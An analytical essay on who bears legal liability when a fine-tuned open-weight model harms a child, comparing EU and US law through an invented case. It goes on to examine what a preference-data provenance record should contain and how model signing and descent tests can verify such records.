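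The German government's draft had the same exemption, according to heise online's *Update for liability law*. The exemption's limits are less clear. Januschewsky, who runs a small business, doubts that a free tool on a company's own website would qualify, and that seems right. If B were a consultancy that published models to attract clients, the upload would be part of its business rather than a hobby.

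A commercial B could also be liable because it changed A's model. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then puts it on the market, counts as its manufacturer. Product safety rules may define what is substantial. Where they don't, the change must meet two conditions:

- It alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee.
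- It creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

This test does not depend on compute. B's run is far too small to make B a provider under the AI Act's guidelines, but it could still be a substantial modification here if it made the model more dangerous for children. If A had written in its risk assessment that tuners might reverse the model's opinions, B could argue that A foresaw the change. B might still be liable as the maker of the derivative.

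A modifier can also defend itself by proving that the defect is in a part of the product it didn't affect. This defence works for a bicycle with new brakes and an old frame, but it is hard to apply to a model after B has adjusted all 8 billion weights. A court would learn more by comparing the original model's answers with those of B's version.

A's position depends on why it released the weights, since giving a product away can still be commercial. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (Foster, 2025) argues that leading developers open their models as part of a market strategy, which supports treating A's release as a business decision. Even then, A is not liable if it proves that the defect probably didn't exist when the model reached the market. Its original weights are public, so it can show the court its model's 20 answers out of 100 against B's 80. The 20 could still embarrass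 A if it had marketed the model for children.

The pupil can demand the whole €20,000 from any party that is liable. If D and C are both liable, D can pay her and then try to recover a share from C. The directive lets D give up that right by contract if C was a small enterprise when it supplied the merge.

The hub will seldom have to pay. Intermediaries keep their protection under the Digital Services Act, except for platforms where consumers buy from traders. Such a platform can be liable if it makes the product look like its own and then fails to identify a responsible company in the EU, or the supplier, within a month of a request. That exception would not apply here, because the pupil bought nothing from Hugging Face and B sold nothing there.

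### Evidence that D doesn't have

Once the pupil has made her claim plausible, the court can order D to disclose relevant evidence, and D may have to compile documents that don't yet exist. If D refuses, the court presumes the app was defective. Courts must protect trade secrets, for example by limiting who may read a document, but secrecy alone doesn't excuse D from producing the document.

The order covers only evidence at D's disposal, which doesn't include B's pairs or the instruction to the judge. The directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law. If B is a volunteer group that the directive doesn't cover, the pupil can't use the directive to sue the people who hold the best evidence.

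She may not need that evidence to win. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided she shows that they are likely. One example of such difficulty in the preamble is having to explain the inner workings of an AI system. Reed Smith notes that the Finnish and Swedish proposals use less demanding wording, which could help claimants there. D can rebut the presumption, but has little evidence for doing so without B's records.

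### The AI liability law that the EU withdrew

The directive leaves national negligence law in place, so the pupil could still sue volunteers for carelessness. A separate AI liability directive would have made such claims easier. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused a system's output.

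In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules. The centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. That is a weak answer for the pupil, because the Act is enforced with fines, which don't compensate her. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to an exploding phone charger, whose manufacturer has to pay. But her comparison overstated the gap, because the new product rules already treat an app much like a charger when it causes an injury.

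A narrower gap remains. Van Sparrentak wants liability to cover testing and development, before any product reaches the market. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, interviewed by Jahangir (2026) in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, describes a similar worry among lawmakers that people and businesses aren't fully protected when large companies' experiments cause harm. Reviving the 2022 text wouldn't do much about B, since its disclosure rule covered only high-risk systems and a homework helper probably isn't one.

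### What American courts have decided

In the United States, state law governs most injury claims. To prove negligence, the pupil must show that a defendant owed her a duty of care, breached it and injured her as a result. Under product liability, she may not have to prove carelessness, though the test for a defective design is often close to a test of whether the design was reasonable. Product liability applies to businesses that sell or distribute products, so the volunteers would face only a negligence claim.

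The leading decision on chatbots is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A 14-year-old boy had died by suicide after long conversations with a character on Character.AI, and his mother sued. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, let most of the claims proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that a chatbot's output is protected speech.

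Conway let the mother pursue Google too, partly on the theory that Google had supplied a component and substantially participated in integrating it. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury tested that theory. The theory would fit Lab A poorly, since A had no part in building D's app and American law doesn't usually make the supplier of a sound component pay when another company builds something dangerous with it.

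In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host sued for defamation after ChatGPT invented an accusation of embezzlement against him. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because the host had not shown negligence. The judge gave weight to OpenAI's warnings and its work on reducing errors. Similar evidence would help D against a negligence claim in America, but taking care is no defence to strict liability in the EU.

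Neither case involved an independent tuner or downloaded weights. No American court appears to have held a tuner, or the original developer of an open-weight model, liable for a derivative's answers.

### California's AB 316

Under California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI can't defend itself by claiming that the AI caused the harm autonomously. That wording covers A, B, C and D, so B can't argue that its model arrived at the marriage advice by itself, even if the advice is an accidental result of tuning.

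The pupil still has to prove her claim, since the statute doesn't create one. The statute also preserves other defences, including arguments about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. B could still argue that it never expected anyone to use the model with children, and D could still blame B.

In California, D can save a lot of money by blaming others. Suppose a jury in a negligence case awards $20,000 for therapy and $200,000 for suffering, and assigns 50% of the fault to the relatives, 30% to D and 20% to B. D may have to pay the whole $20,000, because defendants are jointly liable for economic losses. For suffering, each owes only its own share, so D pays $60,000. If nobody can find B, the pupil loses $40,000. Under the EU directive, D would owe her the full amount, as far as national law allows damages for suffering.

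For the pupil's injury, the likely results are these:

| Party | EU product liability | American state law |
|---|---|---|
| D | Liable if the missing safeguard counts as a defect | The most likely defendant, in negligence or for a defective design |
| C | Liable for a defective component if it acts commercially | A negligence claim is possible, but C's duty to the pupil is uncertain |
| B | As for C; volunteers face only national negligence law | A negligence claim is possible, and AB 316 removes the autonomy excuse |
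| A | Probably not liable, because the defect came later | Probably not liable for a sound component |
| Hub | Probably protected as an intermediary | Probably protected by Section 230 |

Section 230, a 1996 federal law, generally shields online services from liability for content that others provide. The hub can invoke it for B's files. D would have a harder time doing so, because its own product generates the answers.

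### Slanted answers and other harms without a claim

Most of what people dislike about a derivative's values will never resemble this case. Another pupil may read a hundred family-first answers and come to agree with them. She has no diagnosis or damaged property, so she has no claim under the directive, and American negligence law would rarely help. Her parents, who may hold the opposite view, have no claim either. The result would be the same if a model's answers had led her to abandon her family's traditions.

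An app that slightly shifts the opinions of 100,000 pupils may have a large total effect, but no pupil can prove in court that their own view would have been different without it. If the law changed to allow claims without that proof, judges would have to decide which views are acceptable, as would a hub that approved only acceptable views.

The EU directive doesn't treat discrimination by itself as damage, but equality laws may. If D's essay marker gave girls lower grades for writing about leaving home, they might have a claim under those laws. Such claims can also extend beyond the organisation that uses a tool. In the American case *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge allowed a job applicant to sue the supplier of hiring software as an agent of the employers that used it, and in May 2025 let age discrimination claims proceed on behalf of a nationwide group. The agency reasoning depends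 on employers having delegated part of their decision to the supplier, whereas nobody delegated anything to Lab A or to B.

A school may also have a claim if D promised a neutral tutor and delivered a slanted one. That claim would rest on the false promise, so a company that says nothing about its model's values runs less risk than one that describes them inaccurately. Liability alone may therefore lead D to say less about its model's values.

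### Should the upstream developer pay?

Guido Calabresi's 1970 book on the economics of law, *The Costs of Accidents*, argues that losses should fall on whoever could have avoided them most cheaply. Different parties could have avoided different harms from a derivative, so each is a plausible candidate to pay.

The case for making A pay is that it can foresee tuning and has the means to test for its effects. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, give the strongest reasons for duties on upstream developers. They argue that a release cannot be undone and that licences are weak, citing reports that Chinese military researchers used Meta's models although the licence forbade it. Even well-meaning tuners can weaken safeguards in ways that standard tests don't detect. *Beyond the Binary* concludes that developers should release advanced models openly only with credible evidence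 that the risks can be mitigated.

Slater wants duties to follow knowledge and control, and gives the example of a California law that required operating systems to collect users' ages at account setup. Many volunteer-run versions of Linux have no central accounts, so lawmakers exempted those who distribute software under licences that let people copy, change and share it. Companies that run accounts still had to collect ages. Slater also cites Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's argument that safety depends on both the model and how people deploy it. For example, an answer that defends parental authority could be useful in a debating exercise but harmful to a frightened child.

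The two positions are compatible until release. Up to then, A has complete control of the weights and can learn a good deal about them, so Slater's principle also supports a duty to test. The positions conflict over harm that A can foresee but can prevent only by keeping the weights private. Withholding a model may be justified if it could help someone make a pathogen, which is the kind of danger that most concerns Özcan and colleagues. They also warn against treating all open models alike, since some of the ten most downloaded text models were about 400 times larger than others.

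For values, the argument from foreseeability would hold A responsible for too much. A could tune its own model in 10 directions on each of 20 contested topics for $6,600 to $10,600, at the $33 to $53 per run estimated earlier, and would probably find that many of the 200 runs worked. But A could reliably block B's norms only by not releasing the model, which would also block people who tune for the opposite norms. So it is fair to hold A to account for dangerous behaviour already in its weights and for false statements about them, but not for every opinion that somebody else might add.

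### Should the tuner pay?

B is most directly connected to the advice because it chose the norm and wrote the instruction. It could have told everyone about both in a paragraph. If responsibility depends on intention and knowledge, B should answer first.

But B intended to favour family duty, which is lawful, and did not intend to injure a child. It knows its pairs but may not know their side effects, and it doesn't know that D exists. The case for making B pay is much stronger if it advertised the model for advising teenagers, or had found in its own tests that the model sent frightened children back to their families.

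Financial liability is also a poor way to influence three volunteers. The threat of unlimited damages would frighten off careful hobbyists and researchers with savings to lose, while a pseudonymous group could ignore it. The EU exemption for non-commercial software is therefore sensible, but B could still have been required to disclose what it did, since writing down an instruction takes almost no effort. California's AB 2013 requires a crude version of this disclosure and doesn't exempt small developers.

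### Should the hub or the deployer pay?

As the hub, Hugging Face can influence nearly every tuner at once. That is a better reason to make it ask uploaders for information than to make it pay for injuries. It hosts far more models than its staff could examine, and it doesn't know that a homework app contains C's merge. If it had to pay for injuries, it would probably remove small uploaders first, including many whose models have harmed nobody.

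D profits from the app and knows who uses it. On Foster's account, A may also gain from open release, through influence or a larger market for its other products. But A's gain is hard to trace to any one derivative, while D charges for the answers that caused the injury. D can also spread the cost across its users. If 50,000 pupils use the app and D has to pay €220,000 in a year, that comes to €4.40 per pupil.

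The second point is weaker than it looks. D knows that its users are children, but a company that builds a homework app may test algebra and essay writing and never think of forced marriage. It should, because children will ask a chatbot about more than homework. D is also the only party in the chain that can test the model with D's own instructions and add a safeguard before a child sees the answer. Making D pay first is therefore reasonable, even though B chose the norm.

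The burden on D would be fairer if D could find out what it was buying. An insurer covering the app has a reason to ask which models went into it, who judged their training data and under what instructions, and to charge more if D can't answer. But the insurer has this reason only for injuries it might have to pay for, so insurance would do little about answers that are merely one-sided.

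## What would a record of preference data have to contain?

An insurer may want to know who judged the app's training data. Group B decided that before D had heard of the model. B could have documented its decisions in a provenance record, which states where the preference data came from, who or what judged it, under which instructions, and which model it trained. If C had passed the record on to D, D could now give it to the insurer, the school or a court.

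These readers would all want to know who or what the judge was, whose norms it applied, what B had told it to do, and which model its verdicts shaped. The record can omit any field that doesn't help answer one of these questions.

### From questions to fields

The prompts show where B's norms ought to appear. If the app gives one-sided advice about military service and none of B's prompts mention it, the advice is probably inherited or accidental. The record should give the number of prompts, their topics and their source.

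The record should also name the model that wrote the answers, since a judge can choose only between the answers it receives. If no answer suggests that a frightened teenager talk to a counsellor, the judge cannot favour that suggestion. The model that wrote the answers can also pass on its own habits, as GPT-3.5 seems to have done to the Llama model that Bhatia and colleagues trained on its conversations.

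If people judged the pairs, the record should state how many people did so, how B recruited them and what training they had. If an AI judged them, the record should state its exact version, because companies replace models without changing the brand name, and a newer version can reverse a ranking.

The record should contain the full text of the judge's instructions, with any examples B gave the judge, because a summary can leave out wording that matters. "Judged for the quality of family advice" truthfully describes both "favour family duty" and "favour family duty unless someone is in danger", but those two instructions could lead to very different homework apps.

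Preference data can easily lose disagreement between the people who judged the answers. Suppose five people judge the marriage pair and three prefer the family-first answer. DPO needs one winner, so B stores the same chosen and rejected answers as it would after a unanimous vote. To preserve the difference, the record must include the individual votes and the rule for settling them.

Filtering can change a model's values without leaving any sign in the final data. B's judge might side with the child in a few thousand pairs about violence at home, despite its instruction, and B might delete these verdicts as mistakes. An auditor could then read every remaining pair and never learn that the judge had made an exception.

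Mixing weights determine how often each part of the data appears in training. If half of B's 60,000 pairs concern the family, and B trains on those twice and the rest once, family questions make up 60,000 of 90,000 training examples, or two-thirds. The other training settings matter too. In Bhatia and colleagues' experiment, the pairs that sharply shifted a model's stance with DPO hardly moved it with PPO.

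Finally, the record needs separate fingerprints, or hashes, for the pairs, Lab A's weights and B's own model, so that readers know exactly which files it describes. A fingerprint is a short code that a computer calculates from a file, and changing a single character of the file produces a different code.

### Whose opinion is a verdict?

A record could fill all these fields and still not show whose opinion the verdicts express. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators, the people who compare answers. They may extend the designer's view to cases the designer has no time to judge. They may supply evidence about a fact or about what a community believes. Or they may have authority of their own, as members of a representative group whose decision binds the designer even if the designer disagrees.

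Coyne's main example of extension is OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they favoured annotators who agreed with them at least 75% of the time. Anthropic's researchers came closer to the evidence model in their HH-RLHF project. They let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and didn't select them for agreement. Coyne's example of authority is "jury learning", which models each annotator separately so that a developer can decide which groups should determine a verdict, and in what proportions.

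The record must name a different party depending on the annotators' role. If they extended B's view, the record must name B and quote its instruction, but it matters little who the annotators were. If they supplied evidence, the record must state their expertise or the community whose beliefs they were reporting. If they had authority, it must name the population they represented, explain how B drew the sample, and state whether B had agreed to accept the result.

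The appropriate check also depends on the annotators' job. Comparing their verdicts with B's own makes sense if they are meant to extend B's view, but if they are meant to speak for the public, it penalises them for reporting public views that differ from B's. Suppose B advertises that 500 parents decided what its model should advise, but drops the parents who disagreed with B. Coyne calls this sort of practice "responsibility laundering", because responsibility appears to move to the annotators while the designer keeps control. The record's selection and filtering fields would show that B had dropped those parents.

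Coyne thinks that the evidence and authority models spread some of the responsibility, because they give a designer reasons not to interfere. This is true of a designer who does not interfere, but B would still have chosen the population, worded the question and decided to release the model. An annotator paid 50 cents an item is also a poor candidate to answer for what an app tells a child.

With an AI judge, the record has to name both the judge and the party that chose the principle it applies. Coyne discusses constitutional AI, in which a model applies written principles to possible answers, and B's procedure is similar. B extends its own view by choosing the principle, but the judge's understanding of "family duty" comes from its training at another company. So B answers for the norm, and readers need the judge's name to investigate how it interpreted that norm. If a representative public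 group had written the principle, as in a variant called collective constitutional AI, the record would have to name that group too.

Coyne recommends the authority model for political controversies, so three volunteers would have to seek binding input from a representative group. That seems too demanding to require of every tuner. A religious association may reasonably want a model that reflects its own teaching, and Coyne accepts that designers have an interest in how their models speak. But the association should tell its users plainly that the model expresses the association's view.

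### What PRISM's records reveal

PRISM shows how much a preference dataset can preserve. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers and sought prompts about values and cross-cultural controversies. *PRISM-X* (2026), which uses the data to study personalised models, reports that participants from 75 countries filled in a survey about their background and their use of language models before talking to any model. They also described their values and wrote a "constitution" of two to five sentences on how an AI should behave.

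Each participant then wrote a prompt and rated answers from up to four models on a sliding scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software converted the slider's position to a hidden score from 1 to 100, so that earlier scores wouldn't anchor later ones. The best-rated model continued the conversation, and the participant compared two more of its answers at each turn. In Britain and the United States, samples of 300 participants match the census by age, gender and ethnicity. A pseudonymous ID links every rating to the participant's profile.

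A developer could use PRISM as evidence of what different people prefer, or use its census samples to try to give a population some authority. But the dataset can't document a model that somebody else trains on it, so that developer still has to record which ratings it used and how it combined them.

Because PRISM keeps an ID with every rating, outsiders could look for people who contradicted themselves. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found 44 cases in which a participant gave identical answers from the same model to the same prompt scores at least 15 points apart. One participant rated a polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. They concluded that in 25 cases the person probably had no real preference. In 14 others, people seemed to have formed an opinion on the spot, for example about a neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good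 role model. Only four cases involved contested values, so they are weak evidence about how stable people's views on marriage are.

### When removing annotators changes the answer

Ghafouri and colleagues also examined the dataset from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which Americans rate the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. One annotator rated a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 in one wording and 0 in another. In the three pairs of prompts the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of annotators' ratings differed by more than 30 points.

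To test whether inconsistency affects the resulting labels, they grouped the prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm. They compared how much each annotator's ratings varied within a theme with how much they varied across random sets of prompts the same person had rated. The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average than the other half. The researchers then repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and took a majority vote, with 50 as the line between harmless and harmful. They report that filtering out the inconsistent annotators flipped the majority label for 18.6% of prompts.

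That figure is probably too high for the comparison it describes, because it seems to add two comparisons together. According to an appendix, 17 prompts changed label when only the consistent half voted, and 11 did when only the inconsistent half voted. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so 17 would be about 11%, and the two counts together would be almost 19%.

The measure of inconsistency is also debatable. Prompts within a theme differ in harmfulness, so an annotator who draws careful distinctions can look less consistent than one who rates everything at 90. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a trained model. *PluriHarms* is limited to English prompts and American annotators.

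Even at 11%, the choice of whose ratings to count changed one label in nine, and nobody could detect this from the final labels. A record should therefore keep each person's individual ratings under a pseudonymous ID, along with the rule for combining them. It should also keep the time of each rating, the exact wording and the order of the answers. Developers have to plan to repeat a few items in a later session, because they can't measure a person's consistency if that person saw each item only once.

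The same applies to an AI judge, which may favour whichever answer comes first. B can rerun some pairs with the answers swapped and count how often the verdict changes. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that agreement with human labels is weaker evidence of a good judge, because the labellers may have had no stable opinion.

### What existing formats leave out

Few tuners even name their data. Jewitt and colleagues found that 7.1% of Hugging Face models declare their training data in the card's labelled fields. Others may name it in the text below, so actual disclosure is somewhat higher. But the 7.1% includes datasets for every stage of training, so the share of models that name a preference dataset in those fields can't exceed it. Group B's one-line link to `group-b/family-pairs` would already put it among the few better-documented tuners.

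Several formats could hold more. This table compares six of them with the fields B's readers need. "Free text" means B could include the information in a general description, but the format has no specific field for it.

| Field | Hugging Face dataset card | SPDX 3.0 | EU documentation form | EU public summary | China's standard (2024 draft) | Template by Chae and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
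| Model that wrote the answers | Free text | Free text | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Judge | Free text | Free text | Free text | Unclear | People only | Yes |
| Instruction to the judge | Free text | Free text | Free text | No | Yes | No |
| Disagreement | Free text | Free text | No | No | Yes | No |
| Filtering | Free text | Yes | Yes | In part | Corrections | In part |
| Mixing weights | No | Free text | Free text | No | Share of safety data | In part |
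| Training settings | No | Yes | General description | No | No | No |
| Parent model | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Fingerprints | No | Yes | Model only | No | No | No |

A dataset card is the description page for a dataset on the Hugging Face hub. The template has optional sections for the annotation process and for who the annotators were, and a conscientious tuner could put the whole instruction there. But the card describes the data, and it doesn't have to mention the models trained on the same pairs, of which there can be many with different settings.

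SPDX is a machine-readable format for listing the components of software. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) describes the AI and dataset profiles added to SPDX in version 3.0, released in April 2024. The AI profile covers a model's versions, licences, architecture, data sources, training configuration and risks. The dataset profile covers suppliers, collection, preprocessing, intended use and known biases. Together they could link Lab A's model to B's and record the fingerprints, so they are a natural basis for the AI bill of materials that the House committees want. However, neither profile has a dedicated field for an AI judge or its instruction, so a file could look complete but omit both.

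If B were a provider, the documentation form in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models would require it to describe how it obtained, selected and annotated its data. The form has no separate field for the instruction given to a judge, so B might only need to write "An AI model compared the answers for quality" unless the AI Office asked for more. The public summary requires even less, mainly the sources of the data and the models that generated any synthetic data. It is uncertain whether a model that only picked the better answers counts as one of these.

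China's standard has the most detailed rules on instructions and disagreement. The final text, GB/T 45674-2025, is *Cybersecurity technology—Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (2025), from China's market regulator, SAMR. It took effect on November 1, 2025. ChineseStandard.net, a seller, lists it as recommended (*Cybersecurity technology*, 2025), so it isn't binding in itself. But according to a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the national standard for public AI services refers to it for annotation. Officials may well expect companies to follow it when they file a service.

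CSET also translated the April 2024 draft, in *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). The draft expressly covers preference data, though it may differ in places from the final version. It requires written annotation rules that state the objectives, data format, methods and quality indicators. If annotators disagree, an arbitrator decides and keeps a record. A log of corrections must identify the original annotator and the corrector, and keep both versions with their times. Nobody may hold two of the four roles (annotator, reviewer, arbitrator and supervisor) in the same task, so a group of three volunteers could not comply.

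The draft suits a company with many human annotators better than it suits B. It allows automatic annotation but defines an annotator as a person, and it doesn't require a record to name an AI judge or the model trained on its verdicts. It mainly covers forbidden content, and a whole batch is void if more than 5% of its safety-related items break the rules. A companion standard on training data requires metadata such as web addresses and the names of datasets and organisations (Digital Policy Alert, *TC260 adopted Data Security Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-training Standards*), but neither standard is designed to inform parents.

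The card template by Chae and colleagues comes closest to covering an AI judge. For each stage of tuning, the developer marks whether the feedback came from people, an AI or both. If an AI gave feedback, the developer names it and its provider, states when in training it was used, and estimates how much of its feedback people verified. A separate part covers models that influenced the result without contributing weights, and includes a box for "safety-relevant norms and policies". Anyone who makes a derivative model must update or replace the card.

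With this template, D would learn which company's model judged B's pairs, but not that B had told the judge to put family duty first, because the template has no field for instructions. The omission is surprising, since two tuners could give the same judge opposite instructions and fill in identical cards.

### A record for Group B's model

B's record could fit on a page. All the names and numbers here are invented:

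```
MODEL           group-b/family-8b, version 1.0
PARENT          lab-a/base-8b, version 1.0
NORM            Family duty comes before individual choice
WHO CHOSE IT    Group B's three members, without outside advice
PROMPTS         70,000, from writer-co/writer-32b
ANSWERS         Two per prompt, from the same model:
                one for family duty, one for individual choice
JUDGE           judge-co/judge-70b, version 2026-03
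INSTRUCTION     "Choose the answer that gives more weight
                to duties towards parents and family."
JUDGE'S ROLE    Extends Group B's view; represents no public
ORDER CHECK     3,500 pairs with the answers swapped;
                same verdict in 3,185 (91%)
REMOVED         5,600 near-duplicates
                2,300 unclear verdicts
                2,100 verdicts for individual choice,
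                mostly about violence or forced marriage
KEPT            60,000 pairs: 30,000 on family,
                15,000 on religion, 15,000 on work and school
HUMAN CHECK     600 of the kept pairs; B's members preferred
                the other answer in 18 (3%); not corrected
MIXING          Every pair once; no other data
TRAINING        DPO, beta 0.1, batches of 32, 1,875 steps,
                learning rate 5e-7, all weights
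NOT TESTED      Questions from children; other languages
FINGERPRINTS    Pairs   9c41...e07b
                Parent  2fd8...41aa
                Model   b735...09cd
ACCESS          Pairs and votes on request
```

The record's entry on the 2,100 deleted verdicts should worry D. In those verdicts the judge had made an exception for people in danger, and B removed them. Each prompt came with one answer on either side, so all 60,000 remaining verdicts favour family duty, with no counterexample for a pupil whose relatives are forcing her to marry. D could add a safeguard before launch or choose another model. If D had the record and did neither, the pupil's lawyers could use it as evidence against D.

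In the human check, B's own members disagreed with the judge on 3% of the sample, which suggests about 1,800 such pairs in the full set. The judge's instruction was cruder than the views of the people who wrote it. On Coyne's extension model, the judge's only job was to choose as B would, so B had no reason to let the judge's verdicts on those pairs stand.

A researcher with access to the pairs could use the record to run the neutral-judge comparison, but would first have to restore the 2,100 deleted pairs.

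C's record can be much shorter. It needs the names and fingerprints of both parent models, the merge proportions, and copies of the parents' records. D would add its standing instructions and the results of its own tests. If C's other parent has no record, C should state that so D doesn't assume the history is complete.

### Privacy, secrecy and cost

A detailed record can endanger annotators. PRISM's IDs are pseudonymous, but a colleague may still recognise someone from a profile that gives their country, their age and a few sentences about their values. The risk is greater for annotators who give opinions on religion or homosexuality in a country that punishes people for certain views on those subjects.

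Most readers don't need those profiles. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic and psychological traits explained little or none of the variation in annotators' consistency, so readers can check consistency with only the ratings and a random ID for each annotator. A developer who claims to speak for a population must show whom it asked, but group totals are usually enough, and an independent auditor can examine the individual profiles under a duty of confidentiality. B's record raises fewer privacy concerns because an AI did the judging. If B had taken its prompts from real conversations, it would have to remove personal details before showing the pairs to anyone.

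Companies also have reasons to keep their preference data secret. Anyone with B's 60,000 pairs could train a close copy of its model for about $50, and a firm that had paid people for those verdicts would understandably object. But B can still publish the record, with a fingerprint of the file in place of the pairs, and show the file only to a regulator or a court, much as EU providers give their technical documents to the AI Office on request.

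The norm and the instruction should be public in any case. They may have commercial value, but users can also learn from them which way the advice leans, and a company that sells advice to children has a weak claim to keep that secret. If a long instruction contains details that help people evade a model's safeguards, the developer can leave them out as long as it marks where it did so.

Tuners will often have a less respectable motive for secrecy. Many AI companies forbid customers to use their models' output to build competing models, so a tuner who names the judge could be admitting to a breach of contract. The line about deleted verdicts could also help someone sue B. Voluntary records will therefore tend to come from tuners with little to hide. A rule could reduce the problem by letting tuners name the judge confidentially, but D would then have to rely on whoever received the name.

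Chae and colleagues take seriously the criticism that compulsory disclosures burden the people who write them and rarely help their intended readers. They reply that model cards are for technically capable developers, unlike the privacy notices that consumers ignore. That description fits C and D, but parents will need a sentence in the app rather than a page of settings. The Chae template is also long, with eight numbered sections after an introduction and dozens of boxes, and volunteers are more likely to complete a single page.

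Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that checking the judgements by repeating a few items adds 5 to 10% to an annotation budget. In their example, 500 repeated judgements at 50 cents each add $250 to a $5,000 project. Including reworded items as well brings the increase to 15 to 25%, and a full study with delayed retests and interviews adds at least 50%. The expense of a full study makes sense for a dataset that thousands of people will use, but not for B.

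B's order check is cheap. If a pair takes 1,000 tokens to read and the judge costs $5 per million tokens, judging all 70,000 pairs costs $350 and repeating 3,500 of them adds $17.50. B already had most of the rest of the record on its computer. If B saves the instruction, the judge's version and the list of deleted pairs as it works, writing them up might take an afternoon. Two years later it may be impossible, because B may have lost the files and the judge's developer may have retired the model.

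## Can such a record be checked against the model?

Group B could write its one-page record in an afternoon, and inventing most of it would take even less time. Before relying on the record, D would want to know whether the files are the ones B released, whether the model descends from Lab A's, whether B re-tuned it on the 60,000 pairs and nothing else, and whether those pairs favour what B claims they do. Good tests exist for the files and the descent, but the claims about the data are much harder to check.

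### An unaltered file

D can compute the model's fingerprint and compare it with the one in the record. But someone who breaks into B's account and swaps the model can also swap the fingerprint on the page. B can guard against this by digitally signing the list of fingerprints with a private key that only B holds. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the key's holder signed exactly that list.

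*Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced a tool for this from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). It works with models of any format and size. B can sign with its own key or with Sigstore, a service that ties a signature to a login. If B uses Sigstore, D enters the identity it expects and the login service that verifies it, and the tool checks both against the signature (Sigstore, *Taming the Wild West of ML*). A SciPy conference talk, *From Model to Trust* (2025), extends the method to datasets and associated files, so B could also sign its pairs and its record. HiddenLayer, a security company that helps lead the project, reports that NVIDIA is already adopting the standard for its model catalogue.

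*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry coalition CoSAI, presents signing as a step towards "tamper-proof ML metadata records", but a tamper-proof record can still be false. If B removed 2,100 verdicts but writes that it removed none, its signature on that page is valid. If B signs under a pseudonym, D learns only that the model and the record were signed under the same pseudonym.

The signature does stop B from replacing the dataset unnoticed. If B signs the fingerprint of its pairs on the day of release and gives a court a cleaned-up version two years later, the fingerprints won't match.

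### Descent from the stated parent

Fingerprints can't show that B's model comes from Lab A's, because changing a single weight changes the fingerprint. Researchers have therefore looked for traces of the parent model that remain after tuning.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of whether two models share an origin, based on their weights. Each layer of a model contains thousands of units (14,336 in Llama 3.1 8B). Shuffling the units within a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change the model's answers, so a unit's position depends only on the random numbers from which training began. Tuning alters the units slightly but leaves them in place. The test pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other and measures how well their positions agree. Unrelated models agree only by chance, so the test gives an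 exact p-value, the probability of at least this much agreement if the models had separate origins.

Among 21 models with the same architecture, the test identified all 69 related pairs. One model had been trained on 750 billion tokens beyond its parent, 12,500 times as many as in B's run, so B's model should be an easy case for the test.

A tuner who wanted to hide the parent model could shuffle the units. Zhu and colleagues have a second test that still works after shuffling, and after they retrained individual layers from scratch, though it gives no exact guarantee. In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) built a score that is faster to compute and that shuffling and rescaling do not change. It correctly identified three of ten public models as related to Llama 2 and the other seven as unrelated, but their controlled experiments used models of at most about 30 million parameters.

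These methods need the weights, which D's customers don't have. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that needs only the models' answers. It gives the suspect model and a candidate parent the same random prompts and counts how often both produce the same next token. It also compares the suspect with unrelated "control" models, because any two language models agree some of the time. Suppose B's model matches Lab A's on 1,560 of 3,000 prompts and the closest control on 1,440. If the true rates were equal, a gap that large would arise about once in 1,000 tries. The test counts the models as related only if the suspect matches the candidate parent significantly more often than it matches any control, after correcting for multiple comparisons.

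On two collections totalling more than 600 models, 90–95% of the relationships the test reported were real, and it found 80–90% of those that existed. Using more prompts didn't always help, because they also exposed similarities between models that were unrelated to descent. With only four randomly chosen controls, just 55% of the reported relationships were real on one collection and fewer than 10% on the other. Nikolić and colleagues also assume that the tuner isn't trying to evade the test.

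Similar answers are risky evidence that one model descends from another. Zhu and colleagues found that the predictions of Code Llama and its actual parent, Llama 2, differed more than those of two independently trained models. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that returns a set of models containing all the true relatives with a chosen level of confidence. When several candidates are close, this reflects the uncertainty better than naming one parent.

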